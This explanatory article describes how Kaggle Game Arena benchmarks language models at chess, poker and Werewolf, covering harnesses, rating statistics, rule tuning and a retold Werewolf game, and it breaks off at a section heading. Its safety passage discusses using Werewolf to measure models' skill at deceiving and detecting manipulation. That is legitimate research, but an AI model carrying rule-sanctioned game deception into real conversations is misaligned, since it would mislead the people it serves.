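# Werewolf and Poker in Kaggle Game Arena: How the Benchmarks Work and What They Found

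## What Game Arena is and what was added in February 2026

Kaggle Game Arena is a public platform that ranks language models, AI systems trained on text to respond to prompts, by how well they play games against one another. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Kaggle, a website best known for data-science competitions, opened it in August 2025 with one game, chess. In February 2026 they added Werewolf, a party game in which a group tries to find the liars among them, and heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players can bet up to all their chips. Google's Gemini 3 models ranked highest in chess and Werewolf, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked highest in poker.

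*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the platform team's technical report, gives the fullest account of all three benchmarks.

### Why games

Researchers usually compare language models by giving them the same exam, such as MMLU, which tests general and academic knowledge, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Once several models score near 100%, the scores no longer distinguish them, a problem known as saturation. The questions also circulate on the internet, where AI companies gather training data, so a model may have seen the answers before. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that launched Game Arena, gave both problems as reasons for building it.

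Another approach uses judges instead of an answer key. In Chatbot Arena, the public votes on which of two models did better, and in MT-Bench, a strong model grades the conversations of weaker ones. Saturation is less of a worry because new questions keep arriving. But Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that both human and model judges apply uneven standards and tend to favor long or flattering answers.

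A game can be scored without a judge because its rules determine who won. Its difficulty also has no fixed ceiling, because the opposition gets harder each time a company enters a better model. AI researchers have relied on these properties for decades, with Deep Blue in chess, AlphaGo in Go, and Libratus, which beat top professionals at the same form of poker that Game Arena uses. Each of those programs was built for one game. Google conceded in its launch post that specialized programs such as the chess engine Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". Game Arena tests how well a general system handles a game that it was not built for.

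It is less clear how far games avoid the problem of memorization. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the depth of play "precludes rote memorization", but their own evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. They found that weak models make few illegal chess moves early in a game and many later, and they suspect that memorized openings are part of the reason. They also chose a poker prompt format that models had probably seen often in training. Memorized lines do run out, though, and after that a model has to find its own moves.

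Game results are also relative, unlike exam marks. Beating ten other language models shows that a model is better than those ten at that game, but judging whether any of them plays well requires an outside standard.

### The launch and the builders

Google announced the platform on 4 August 2025, as Virtualization Review (2025) reported the next day, and held a chess exhibition from 5 to 7 August. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) lists the eight entrants: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 4 Opus from Anthropic, Grok 4 from xAI, DeepSeek R1, and Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI. The exhibition used a knockout format, which is entertaining to watch but measures ability poorly because one bad match eliminates a model. Google therefore did not count it toward the ranking and promised a separate schedule with more than a hundred matches between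 every pair of models. The February 2026 chess benchmark used 40 games per pair.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues trace the idea for Game Arena to a discussion between Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and four colleagues. DeepMind staff built the tournament software for chess and poker, and Kaggle's engineers built the underlying platform. Werewolf came from Google Cloud's Office of the Chief Technology Officer. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) introduced it as the platform's first team game and linked it to businesses that want several AI agents to work together.

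The February announcement, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), called the platform "independent". That is an odd description, because Google has owned Kaggle since 2017, people at Google chose the games and wrote the prompts and scoring rules, and Google's own models competed. None of this shows that anyone tilted the results, and Gemini 3 Pro lost chips at poker, which would be unlikely if the benchmark were rigged for Gemini. The better safeguard is that the team has published the code, prompts and full game records, so outsiders can recount the scores or rerun the games, although they can't undo the original choice of games and rules.

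### How a model plays

A language model needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness describes the game to the model, reads its reply and enforces the rules. In chess, for example, it sends the position and previous moves as text, extracts the model's chosen move from the reply, and checks that the move is legal.

In all three games, the harness starts a model's turn by sending it a text description of the current state and what has happened so far. The model must return a single action in a fixed format. In chess, the reply has to end with the words "Final Answer" and a move in standard notation. A Werewolf reply has one field for private reasoning and another for the action, which can be a message, a vote or the use of a special ability. The harness doesn't list the legal moves in chess or the legal bets in poker, so the model has to work those out.

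If the reply is invalid, the harness lets the model try again a small number of times, with very little help. In chess it adds one line to the effect that the move was illegal, and gives no reason. What happens when the retries run out depends on the game:

- A chess model that fails four times on the same turn loses the whole game.
- A poker model that makes two illegal actions in a row checks (passes without betting) if it can, and otherwise folds its hand.
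- A Werewolf player forfeits its turn and stays in the game.

So a garbled answer hurts a model much more in chess than in poker. Losing track of the board greatly lowers its chess score, while a similar lapse in poker loses it at most one hand out of thousands.

The designers tried to keep the prompts neutral, except that they state the goal in each one. They ask for the "strongest move" in chess, tell the model to win as many chips as it can on average in poker, and put the team's victory ahead of the player's own survival in Werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that without a stated goal, a model might reasonably play a friendly game of chess or protect its chips in poker, and its results would then understate its skill. The poker prompt is far from neutral, because it also recommends a style of play.

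The team ran every model through its developer's public API with the default settings. The models had no tools and could not look anything up, so the benchmark measures their own play rather than, for example, their ability to copy moves from the chess engine Stockfish.

After each turn, the platform stores the game state, the action and the model's written explanation, if it gave one. Spectators can read these explanations beside the board or table. They do not affect the rankings, which depend only on wins, losses, draws and chips. They are useful for studying how a model plays, but they may not match what produced the move.

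### Hidden information, schedules and chance

In a game of perfect information, such as chess, every player sees the whole state of the game. In a game of imperfect information, some of the state is hidden, like the two private cards each player holds in poker. Werewolf also hides information, but unevenly, because the two werewolves know each other's identity from the start and the other players don't know who the werewolves are.

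In a round-robin, every model plays every other. In poker, ten models made 45 pairs, and each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. In chess, eleven models made 55 pairs, and each pair played 40 games, for a total of 2,200. Werewolf needs eight players per game, so the models played it in groups, for a total of 31,472 games.

In a round-robin, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, and many games are between models so unequal that the result is predictable. The platform has since dropped the full schedule for this reason. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a replacement in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* that assigns fewer matches to a pair once the results make clear which model is stronger. They tested it on the records of an earlier chess round-robin with 18 models, where it produced almost the same ranking using 1,462 of the 6,120 games.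 Chess is the only game for which they could compare the method with a complete set of real matches, so the evidence for the other games is weaker.

Even 900,000 hands leave some room for luck, so the benchmarks report each score with a 95% confidence interval, a range showing how far chance could have moved it. The team calculates this range with a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws games at random from the record until it has as many as the record holds. It returns each game before drawing the next, so some games appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the scores from this sample. For Werewolf, the team repeated this process 1,000 times and used the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the interval. For poker, the computer draws batches of 100 hands instead of single hands, because what happens in one hand can affect how a model plays the next.

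In chess, OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1009 (interval 928 to 1107), and its newer GPT-5.2 has 933 (interval 849 to 1018). The intervals overlap, so o3's lead is less certain than it looks in the ranking. The intervals account only for luck in the games played, and a different prompt might change a rating by more than that.

### The February 2026 launch

The Werewolf leaderboard was ready first, with an evaluation date of 22 January 2026. Kelly's announcement followed on 2 February, along with an updated chess leaderboard and the first of three daily livestreams. Chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and poker players Nick Schulman, Doug Polk and Liv Boeree commentated on the streams.

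The top eight poker models were scheduled to play each other on the first day, followed on Tuesday by the poker semi-finals and highlights from chess and Werewolf. The poker final and a chess match between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were set for Wednesday 4 February. Kelly said the full poker leaderboard would be released the same day. As in August, the televised knockout was an exhibition, and the rankings came from the full schedule of matches.

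Kelly said each game tests different skills. Chess was meant to measure strategic reasoning, long-term planning and adaptability. Poker was meant to test risk management, because a model has to infer what its opponent holds, adjust to the opponent's style and act under uncertainty. Werewolf was meant to test the "soft skills" of a good assistant, such as communicating, negotiating and coping with ambiguity. Hassabis described the three games as "objective measures of a wide range of real-world skills" in a copy of the announcement that Kelly posted on the developer site DEV Community.

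The results of the games are objective, but Google has supported its claim that they measure real-world skills mostly by analogy. In its 2025 launch post, Google called planning under pressure in a game "analogous" to the thinking that science and business require. This is plausible, but Google has not yet shown that a model's rank in Game Arena predicts how well it does such work.

Google also presented Werewolf as a tool for safety research. Researchers can observe how well a model detects manipulation when it plays a villager and how well it manipulates others when it plays a werewolf, in a setting where successful lies do no harm. The game is a reasonable way to measure these abilities, but it reveals much less about a model's inclination to deceive, because the rules require werewolves to deceive and they are prompted to win. A model that lies skillfully in the game may be honest outside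 it. A high leaderboard rank also doesn't show that a model is safe, since it partly reflects skill at deception.

### The models

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe their selection as the top ten models from five companies as of February 2026, but list eleven. All eleven played chess, ten played poker, and eight played Werewolf.

| Model | Developer | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
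| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Google | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
| o3 | OpenAI | yes | yes | no |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | yes | no | no |
| Grok 4 | xAI | yes | yes | yes |
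| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | xAI | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | yes | yes | no |

Only eight models can therefore be compared across all three games. The most awkward omission is o3, which did well in chess and poker but has no Werewolf result.

These were leading models in February 2026, but by November only five of the original eleven were among the 39 models that Plomecka and colleagues ranked over ten games. Gemini 4 Carbon was first overall. The ten games include chess and poker but not Werewolf.

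## The chess benchmark and its February update

OpenAI's o3 won the knockout chess exhibition of August 2025 with 4-0 victories over Kimi K2, o4-mini and then Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Gemini 2.5 Pro took third place by beating o4-mini 3.5-0.5, according to *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final, Wins Kaggle's AI Chess*.

The play was poor. None of Kimi K2's four games lasted more than eight moves, because each time it failed four times in a row to find a legal move. Pinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, noted that it followed standard openings, then made errors about how pieces moved or where they stood. The final had long games but also big blunders. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said on his stream that Grok had made many mistakes in the final and OpenAI had not, as the BBC reported in *OpenAI beats Elon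 Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*, but o3 also blundered in at least one game. McShane (2025) annotated that game in *LLM chess*: o3 lost its queen for a bishop on move 12, Grok 4 put its own queen where a knight could attack it and the king at once on move 16, and o3 went on to win.

### Knockout and leaderboard

A knockout result can depend on a single game, as it did in one semifinal. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were level after four games, and Grok 4 went through by winning one Armageddon game, a tiebreak in which a draw counts as a win for Black. Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena* gives the score as 3-2. If Grok 4 had lost the tiebreak, Google's model would have played for first place. Claude 4 Opus lost 4-0 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and played no one else, so the results don't show how it would have done against DeepSeek R1, which also went out in the first round.

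The leaderboard comes from a round-robin instead. For the first, in August 2025, Kaggle ran more than 40 games between each pair of models, most of them not broadcast. In the February 2026 version, each model played 40 games against each opponent, half of them as White, because White moves first and has a small advantage.

### What the model sees

On each turn the model receives a list of all the moves so far and the current position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of characters that describes the board row by row. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues included the list as well as the FEN because some of the earliest models had trouble reading FEN but could follow the moves. They also thought the list might help a model adapt to its opponent.

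The sample prompt comes from move 54 of a game. Its FEN string begins "8/8/8/1p3r2", which means three empty rows, then a row with a black pawn and a black rook. White has only a king left. Black can checkmate immediately by moving the rook two squares to the right, but a model has to reconstruct the board from the text to find that move.

Each model is prompted to reason step by step before it moves. The harness accepts small notation errors, such as a missing check symbol, but a model that still hasn't submitted a legal move after three retries loses the game.

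*LLM CHESS* (2025), a separate benchmark, gives models only the current position because, in principle, a good player needs nothing more to find the best move. But a language model can also use the move list to work out where the pieces are, so tests with and without the list require slightly different skills.

### How the ratings work

The chess leaderboard uses Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players gives the expected result between them. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If A and B are the two ratings, then:

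Expected score of the first player = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

In February, Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1325 and o3 was rated 1009. The gap is 316 points, so the exponent is −316/400, or −0.79. Ten to that power is about 0.16, and 1 divided by 1.16 is 0.86. Gemini 3 Pro should therefore score about 86% against o3, or roughly 34 points out of 40. Against Gemini 3 Flash, rated 1297, the gap is only 28 points, so the expected score is 54%.

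The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. The model gives each player a positive strength, choosing the strengths that best fit all 2,200 results. A player with strength *a* has a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*) of beating one with strength *b*. Elo ratings put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point increase means ten times the strength.

Ordinary Elo, as chess federations use it, adjusts ratings after each game or event, so the results depend on the size of the adjustments. Bradley-Terry doesn't require choosing that size, but Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers who compared ranking methods found it accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. Game Arena's round-robin meets that condition. In a round-robin, Bradley-Terry ranks the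 models in the same order as their total points, but it also estimates the gaps between them.

Those estimates depend heavily on the models in the middle. By the formula, Gemini 3 Pro should lose only about one point in 2,000 games to DeepSeek V3.2, the lowest-rated model, so 40 games between them provide almost no information about how far apart they are. The distance comes from adding up smaller gaps down the rankings, such as those from Gemini to o3 and from o3 to Grok 4.

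### Why 1325 is not a human rating

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating wouldn't change its predictions. To fix the scale, the Game Arena team set the lowest-rated model to 0. A rating of 0 therefore doesn't mean that DeepSeek V3.2 can't play chess, and Gemini 3 Pro's 1325 isn't comparable to a human player's rating.

o3's ratings show how much this matters. Kaggle's August 2025 leaderboard also gave estimated human ratings, which Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) reports as 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. Six months later, o3 was rated 1009. The later figure is lower because it uses DeepSeek V3.2 as the baseline, not because o3 became worse at chess.

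To tie the ratings to an outside scale, the team played the models against Stockfish at several skill levels. If a model usually beats one level and usually loses to the next, its strength is between the two. The ratings for those levels come from CCRL, which rates chess engines by playing them against one another, so the scale compares the models with engines more than with people. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call the calibration approximate and say it is less reliable for models stronger or weaker than all the Stockfish levels used.

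Other researchers have used the same approach with different engines and rating scales. *LLM CHESS* first checks whether a model can beat an opponent that moves at random, then tests the promising models against the engine Dragon 1. Dragon 1's lowest level is rated about 250 on the Chess.com scale, and each further level adds 125. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) instead used eight engines and the scale of another site, Lichess. Queen, a language model trained for chess in that study, reached 2697, over 450 points above the Gemini model tested, which was therefore below 2250. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than official ones, so none of these figures transfers directly to another scale.

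Demis Hassabis said on the day of the launch that all the February models still played at a weak amateur level, according to Blockchain News' *Latest Gemini 3 Models Achieve Top Chess Leaderboard Rankings* (2026). Adding February's 316-point gap to o3's estimate from August would put Gemini 3 Pro at about 2000, the level of a strong club player. That sum mixes two leaderboards with different opponents, so it is weak evidence against his assessment, but it suggests that comparisons with human players are imprecise.

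### The February ranking

The table gives the ratings from the main benchmark (Chess Text) and a variant with set openings (Chess Opening). The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Model | Chess Text | Chess Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 (1217–1428) | 1253 (1165–1371) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 (1205–1405) | 1263 (1157–1381) |
| o3 | 1009 (928–1107) | 934 (839–1032) |
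| GPT-5.2 | 933 (849–1018) | 889 (779–985) |
| Grok 4 | 773 (701–868) | 739 (643–821) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 (556–725) | 635 (565–726) |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 (425–603) | 484 (415–578) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 (163–323) | 252 (185–322) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 (124–277) | 228 (146–312) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 (50–211) | 102 (22–185) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

The two Gemini models are well ahead of all the others, and their intervals don't overlap with o3's. It's unclear which of the two is better, since their intervals almost coincide and their order reverses in the variant. The three Claude models are also close together, far below GPT-5 mini.

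DeepSeek V3.2 has no interval because its rating is defined as zero. Every other rating is measured relative to DeepSeek's, so the other models' intervals all include the effect of luck in DeepSeek's results. Two models ranked next to each other near the top can therefore be easier to tell apart than their overlapping intervals suggest.

Kelly called the result a significant improvement over the Gemini 2.5 generation. The February table includes no Gemini 2.5 model, but the exhibition allows a rough comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro split its four regular games with Grok 4 there, while the February ratings imply that Gemini 3 Pro would score about 96% against Grok 4. Four games is a very small sample, but a difference that large is unlikely to be only luck.

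Kelly also wrote that the models' stated reasoning used familiar chess ideas such as pawn structure and king safety, though it may not reflect how the models chose their moves.

### Where the games are decided

To find out when the stronger models pull ahead, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate every position. They converted its evaluations into a probability of winning, put games of different lengths on a common timeline, and averaged the results for each model.

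The models are roughly level after the opening. In the middlegame, the Gemini models build an advantage, while DeepSeek V3.2 and the Claude models steadily lose ground. Gemini 3 Pro's advantage grows against nearly every opponent, with Gemini 3 Flash as the main exception.

The gap between the models opens at about the stage where memorized openings run out. This timing is more informative than the gap itself, because models that win most of their games must get ahead at some point. McShane saw the same pattern in the exhibition, where the models played sensible openings and made serious errors later.

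### Illegal moves

The team also counted retries, which it calls "rethinks". A retry can follow an illegal move or a badly formatted answer, so the count measures general reliability as well as knowledge of the rules.

- The best Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game against every opponent.
- GPT-5.2 typically stayed well below one.
- o3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning needed roughly 0.5 to 1.7.
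- Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten.

A model can need ten retries in a game and still play on, as long as it never fails four times on the same turn. In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20% of the retries came in the first half. The number of retries also varied with the opponent's strength. Leaving the king in check was a common error.

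Models that made fewer invalid attempts generally played better, but GPT-5.2 made fewer than o3 and still finished slightly below it. Choosing good moves is therefore partly a separate skill from choosing legal ones.

Illegal moves can cause most of a weaker model's losses. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the Game Arena chess competition came from illegal moves. They then had the same model write a program to check its own moves, and revise the program whenever it allowed an illegal move. After 64 rounds of revision, the chess program made no errors in their tests. Across 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with these programs won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38%.

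Game Arena allows no such tools, so a low chess rating may reflect poor strategy, trouble keeping track of the board, or both. A company using one of these models for a task with strict rules could fix much of the tracking problem with ordinary software.

### The Sicilian problem

When the models chose their own openings, they kept playing the Sicilian Defense, in which Black answers the advance of White's king's pawn by moving the pawn in front of the queen's bishop. The game in the team's sample prompt and the o3–Grok 4 game that McShane annotated are even identical for the first nine moves on both sides.

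Chess Opening starts each game from one of 20 popular openings in the Lichess database, after one move by each side, because a ranking based on a single opening might mostly reflect which model had memorized it best. The order of the models stays the same apart from the swap at the top, so the ranking doesn't depend on the Sicilian. The middlegame gap and the late surge in retries also reappear. However, the variant is only a mild test of memorization, because these are also the openings people have written about most.

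*Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, uses less familiar positions. It asks for the single best move in each of 100 positions, generated from games whose first six moves on each side were random. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%. The two best of five human players, rated 2400 and 2035, scored 75% on a slightly harder sample of 20 positions. The best model score has since risen to 83%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

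Google's lead doesn't carry over to these puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, scored 51%, while an OpenAI model released on 11 December 2025, the same day as GPT-5.2, scored 60%. Different test conditions could explain this. Epoch AI allows up to a million tokens (word fragments) of output per puzzle, whereas Game Arena uses each developer's default settings. A bad answer also loses only one puzzle, rather than a whole game as in Game Arena.

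## Werewolf: the rules, the moderator and the prompts

Each game of Werewolf has eight players with secret roles. Most players can learn the others' roles only from the votes and the conversation, which includes lies. Players go by first names such as Taylor and Quinn to conceal which model is playing.

### Roles and rules

A moderator runs the game. It is an ordinary program, not a language model, and it begins by dealing eight roles at random:

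- Two werewolves, who know each other.
- A Seer, who learns the role of one player each night.
- A Doctor, who protects one player each night.
- Four ordinary villagers, who have no special ability.

The Seer, the Doctor and the villagers are on the same team, the village, but none of them knows who the others are.

The village wins once it has exiled both werewolves. The werewolves win as soon as they make up half the remaining players, because the village can then no longer outvote them. A player who dies on the first night still wins if their team wins.

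The game starts at night. The moderator asks the Doctor whom to protect, then the Seer whom to investigate, then the werewolves whom to kill. These roles don't see one another's choices, so the order has no effect on who dies. The two werewolves vote one after the other, and the second can see the first one's vote. If they choose different targets, nobody dies. The Doctor can't protect themselves, or the same player two nights in a row.

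In the morning the moderator announces any death and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors then speak in turn for up to two rounds. After that they vote in turn, and later voters can see the earlier votes. The player with the most votes is exiled, and the moderator reveals that player's role too. If the vote is tied, nobody is exiled. A different player starts the discussion and the voting each day.

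The moderator's announcements are the only public information the village can fully trust. Anyone can claim to be the Seer.

### A game from the records

*The Perfect Bluff* (Yui, 2026) retells game 74048843, which Kaggle has released. Five models filled the eight seats, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played on both sides.

| Player | Model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Gemini 3 Pro | Werewolf |
| Jamie | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Werewolf |
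| Alex | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | Seer |
| Charlie | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Doctor |
| Jordan | Gemini 3 Flash | Villager |
| Kai | Gemini 3 Flash | Villager |
| Quinn | GPT-5.2 | Villager |
| Casey | GPT-5.2 | Villager |

On the first night, the werewolves attacked Jordan, but nobody died because Charlie had protected Jordan. Alex investigated Taylor and learned that Taylor was a werewolf.

Alex could have announced the result in the morning but kept quiet, because a Seer who comes forward is the obvious target for the next night. Alex looked for another reason to accuse Taylor. Taylor soon remarked that the Doctor must have made a great save, and Alex argued that only a werewolf could know there had been an attack.

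The argument was poor because the second werewolf to vote can see the first vote, so the pair should hardly ever disagree by accident, and a night without a death almost always means a save. The other players called the accusation a "desperate reach" and exiled Alex by seven votes to one. The moderator then revealed that Alex was the Seer.

The werewolves attacked Casey on the second night, but Charlie, the Doctor, saved Casey. They attacked Casey again on the third night, when Charlie wasn't allowed to repeat the save, and Casey died. Werewolves know whom they attacked, so after a failed attack they know one player the Doctor can't protect the next night.

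On Day 3, the players voted one at a time. When Taylor's turn came, Taylor's partner Jamie already had three of the five possible votes. Jamie would be eliminated anyway, so Taylor could safely vote against Jamie too, and did.

By Day 4 only Taylor, Charlie, Jordan and Quinn were left, and Taylor was under suspicion. Taylor claimed to be the Doctor and gave a list of saves that matched everything the players had seen, using the no-repeat rule to explain Casey's death. Charlie, the real Doctor, objected, and the vote split 2–2, so nobody was exiled. The vote tied again on Day 5. That night the werewolf killed Jordan, whom Charlie had saved the night before and could not save again. On Day 6 Quinn voted with Taylor to exile Charlie. That left one werewolf and one villager, so the werewolves won.

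Yui picked this game as the most remarkable deception in the collection, so it isn't typical. It was also long. In a companion post, Yui (2026) counted 882,510 chat messages in 31,479 games, or about 28 per game. Seven players speaking twice each send 14 messages and five players send 10, so an average game probably ends on the second or third day.

### What chance alone would give the village

To see how much the special roles and the discussion matter, suppose there is no Seer or Doctor and the village exiles one player at random every day. The werewolves kill someone each night, so seven players are alive on the first day, five on the second and three on the third. The village can survive one wrong exile. A second makes the two sides equal in number, and the village loses.

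That leaves three ways for the village to win:

| Day 1 exile | Day 2 exile | Day 3 exile | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf (2/7) | Werewolf (1/5) | Not needed | 6/105 |
| Werewolf (2/7) | Villager (4/5) | Werewolf (1/3) | 8/105 |
| Villager (5/7) | Werewolf (2/5) | Werewolf (1/3) | 10/105 |

The village's chances of winning total 24/105, or about 23%. When Gemini 3 Pro played every seat under Game Arena's final rules, the village won 56.7% of the time. Roles and discussion together more than doubled the village's chances, even though the werewolves could talk too.

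Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) found a much lower baseline in *Werewolf Arena*, an earlier Google Research benchmark with the same eight roles. The village won 1.2% of their 100,000 simulated games without discussion. They present this as evidence of how much communication matters, but most of the gap between 1.2% and 23% comes from their voting rule, which requires more than half of the votes for an exile. Seven random votes rarely produce a majority, so most early days pass without an exile while the werewolves go on killing.

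Bailis and colleagues also report that the village wins 100% of games if the Seer names each werewolf as soon as it finds one and everyone believes the Seer. That can't be right for the simulation they printed. Its werewolves pick their first victim at random from six villagers, and its Doctor protects one of eight players at random, so the Seer dies on the first night in about one game in seven (1/6 × 7/8). The village then has to vote at random, which almost always loses. Still, a Seer whom everyone believes is a huge advantage, and this caused trouble for Game Arena's designers.

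### Balancing the rules

In pilot games, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the standard eight-player rules strongly favored the village. The village's best strategy was for the Seer to come forward immediately and the Doctor to protect the Seer every night. Unless the werewolves happened to kill the Doctor, they couldn't stop the Seer from learning another role each night and announcing it.

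A game like that doesn't test persuasion or lying very well, so the team tried other rules. For each version, Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats in 500 self-play games.

| Rule set | Who speaks and votes first | Tied vote | Doctor may protect self | Doctor may repeat a save | Village wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | Random exile | Yes | Yes | 73.4% ± 3.9 |
| No self-save | Random | Random exile | No | Yes | 72.4% ± 3.9 |
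| Fixed order | Fixed | Nobody leaves | No | Yes | 60.6% ± 4.3 |
| Final | Rotates daily | Nobody leaves | No | No | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

The final rules differ from the standard ones in four ways. The Doctor can't protect themselves, the Doctor can't protect the same player two nights in a row, tied votes remove nobody by day or night, and the first speaker and first voter rotate.

The overall drop of almost 17 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but it is harder to tell which rule caused it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues present the rule changes as a whole as the answer to the Seer-Doctor strategy, and the ban on repeated saves is the one that counters it directly. But they added that ban only in the last step, when the village's win rate fell by 3.9 points, which could easily be chance with 500 games per version. The speaking order also changed in that step, which may have hidden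 some of the ban's effect.

Most of the drop came one step earlier, when the team stopped breaking ties at random and also fixed the speaking order. The study can't separate the effects of those two changes either. The tie rule is the more likely cause, because a day without an exile gives the werewolves another night to kill. In game 74048843, the standard rule would have broken the 2–2 tie on Day 4 by exiling either Taylor or Charlie at random. Exiling Taylor, the werewolf, would have won the game for the village. Exiling Charlie would have left three players and no Doctor, so Taylor would have won that night. Under the new rule, Taylor survived two tied votes and had time to win Quinn over completely.

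### Does it matter that Gemini tested the rules?

Google adjusted the rules using games played only by Gemini 3 Pro, which then finished first on the leaderboard, and this creates an appearance of bias.

The team argues that it needed a stand-in for perfect play, which nobody can calculate for an eight-player game in ordinary language. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues accept that another model would produce different win rates. They claim only that self-play gives "a reliable comparative signal", meaning it shows whether one rule set favors the village more than another.

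Every model plays on both sides, so moving the village's win rate from 73% to 57% doesn't favor any particular model. The scoring method, explained in a later section, also compares models within the same role. These points answer part of the objection.

But rules can suit one style of play more than another. The team removed a strategy that worked too well for Gemini, but other strategies that Gemini seldom tries may work too well for GPT-5.2 or Claude. The comparative argument also doesn't show that the final game is nearly even when different models play together. The team could have checked by running the same four tests with a second company's model. That would have taken 2,000 games, which is few compared with the more than 31,000 in the benchmark. Without that check, there is no evidence that the tuning helped Gemini and little evidence that it didn't.

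The earlier benchmark had weaker evidence of balance. Bailis and colleagues called their rules relatively balanced because each side won between 40% and 60% of self-play games for five of their six models. Each model played only five such games, so that range means two or three wins. A game as lopsided as Game Arena's standard version could often have produced the same result.

### How the software keeps secrets

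The moderator has to show each of the eight players a different view of the same game. It does this with a single event log, a running list of every message, vote and night action. New entries go at the end, and existing entries never change.

Each entry has visibility permissions that specify who may see it. When Alex investigated Taylor, for example, Alex was the only player who could see the result. The werewolves' night votes are visible only to the two werewolves, and speeches during the day are visible to everyone. A part of the software called the event bus checks the permissions and sends each entry only to the players allowed to see it.

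A model never receives another player's secrets, so it can't reveal them by accident. This is safer than giving every model the full record and telling it to ignore parts.

The discussion and voting rules are separate modules, so researchers can replace speaking in turn with everyone writing at once, or voting in turn with a secret simultaneous vote, without changing the rest of the game.

### What a player receives and returns

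Whenever a model has to act, the harness assembles a prompt from four parts:

1. The rules, the model's role and its goal.
2. The current state of the game, such as who is alive and how past votes went, plus anything private to the role, such as the Seer's results.
3. A log of everything the player has observed, in order, together with the model's own earlier reasoning.
4. The task for this moment, such as writing a message to the group or choosing a player to investigate.

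The prompt includes the model's old reasoning because the model otherwise has no memory of its earlier turns. A werewolf who has told a detailed lie on Day 4 needs to tell the same one on Day 6.

The model returns its private reasoning and its action as separate fields in JSON, a common data format. The design follows ReAct, a prompting method in which a model reasons before it acts. Other players see the message or vote but never the reasoning. Without this separation, a model could give away its role just by planning its next move. Yui quotes first-day reasoning in which Alex aimed to get Taylor exiled "without revealing my role prematurely".

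Researchers can also use the private field in the game records to compare what a model wrote for itself with what it told the other players.

A game's log can grow longer than a model can read at once. If the prompt is too long, the harness keeps the latest 75% and tries again, repeating until it fits. This cuts the earliest events first, which could hurt villagers who need to remember who defended whom on Day 1. The harness also tolerates small formatting mistakes, waits and retries when a company's servers fail, and uses fixed rules to filter violent or inappropriate language.

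### Winning as a team

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that the prompt puts the team's victory ahead of a player's own survival because the two can conflict. For example, a villager may need to die to expose a werewolf.

The instruction doesn't determine how to play. A living Seer is valuable to the village, so Alex had both a team reason and a selfish one to stay hidden. Taylor's vote against Jamie also helped the werewolves, since Jamie would have been exiled anyway and the team could still win through Taylor.

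Models don't always seem to pursue the goal, either. In an online discussion of Kelly's announcement, one reader described a featured game in which the werewolf gave up in the last round, confessed and asked the others to vote to exile it. Another reader wondered whether this was a tactic. It might be, if the others took the confession for a bluff, but that is a strange risk when exile means defeat.

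### What changed from Werewolf Arena

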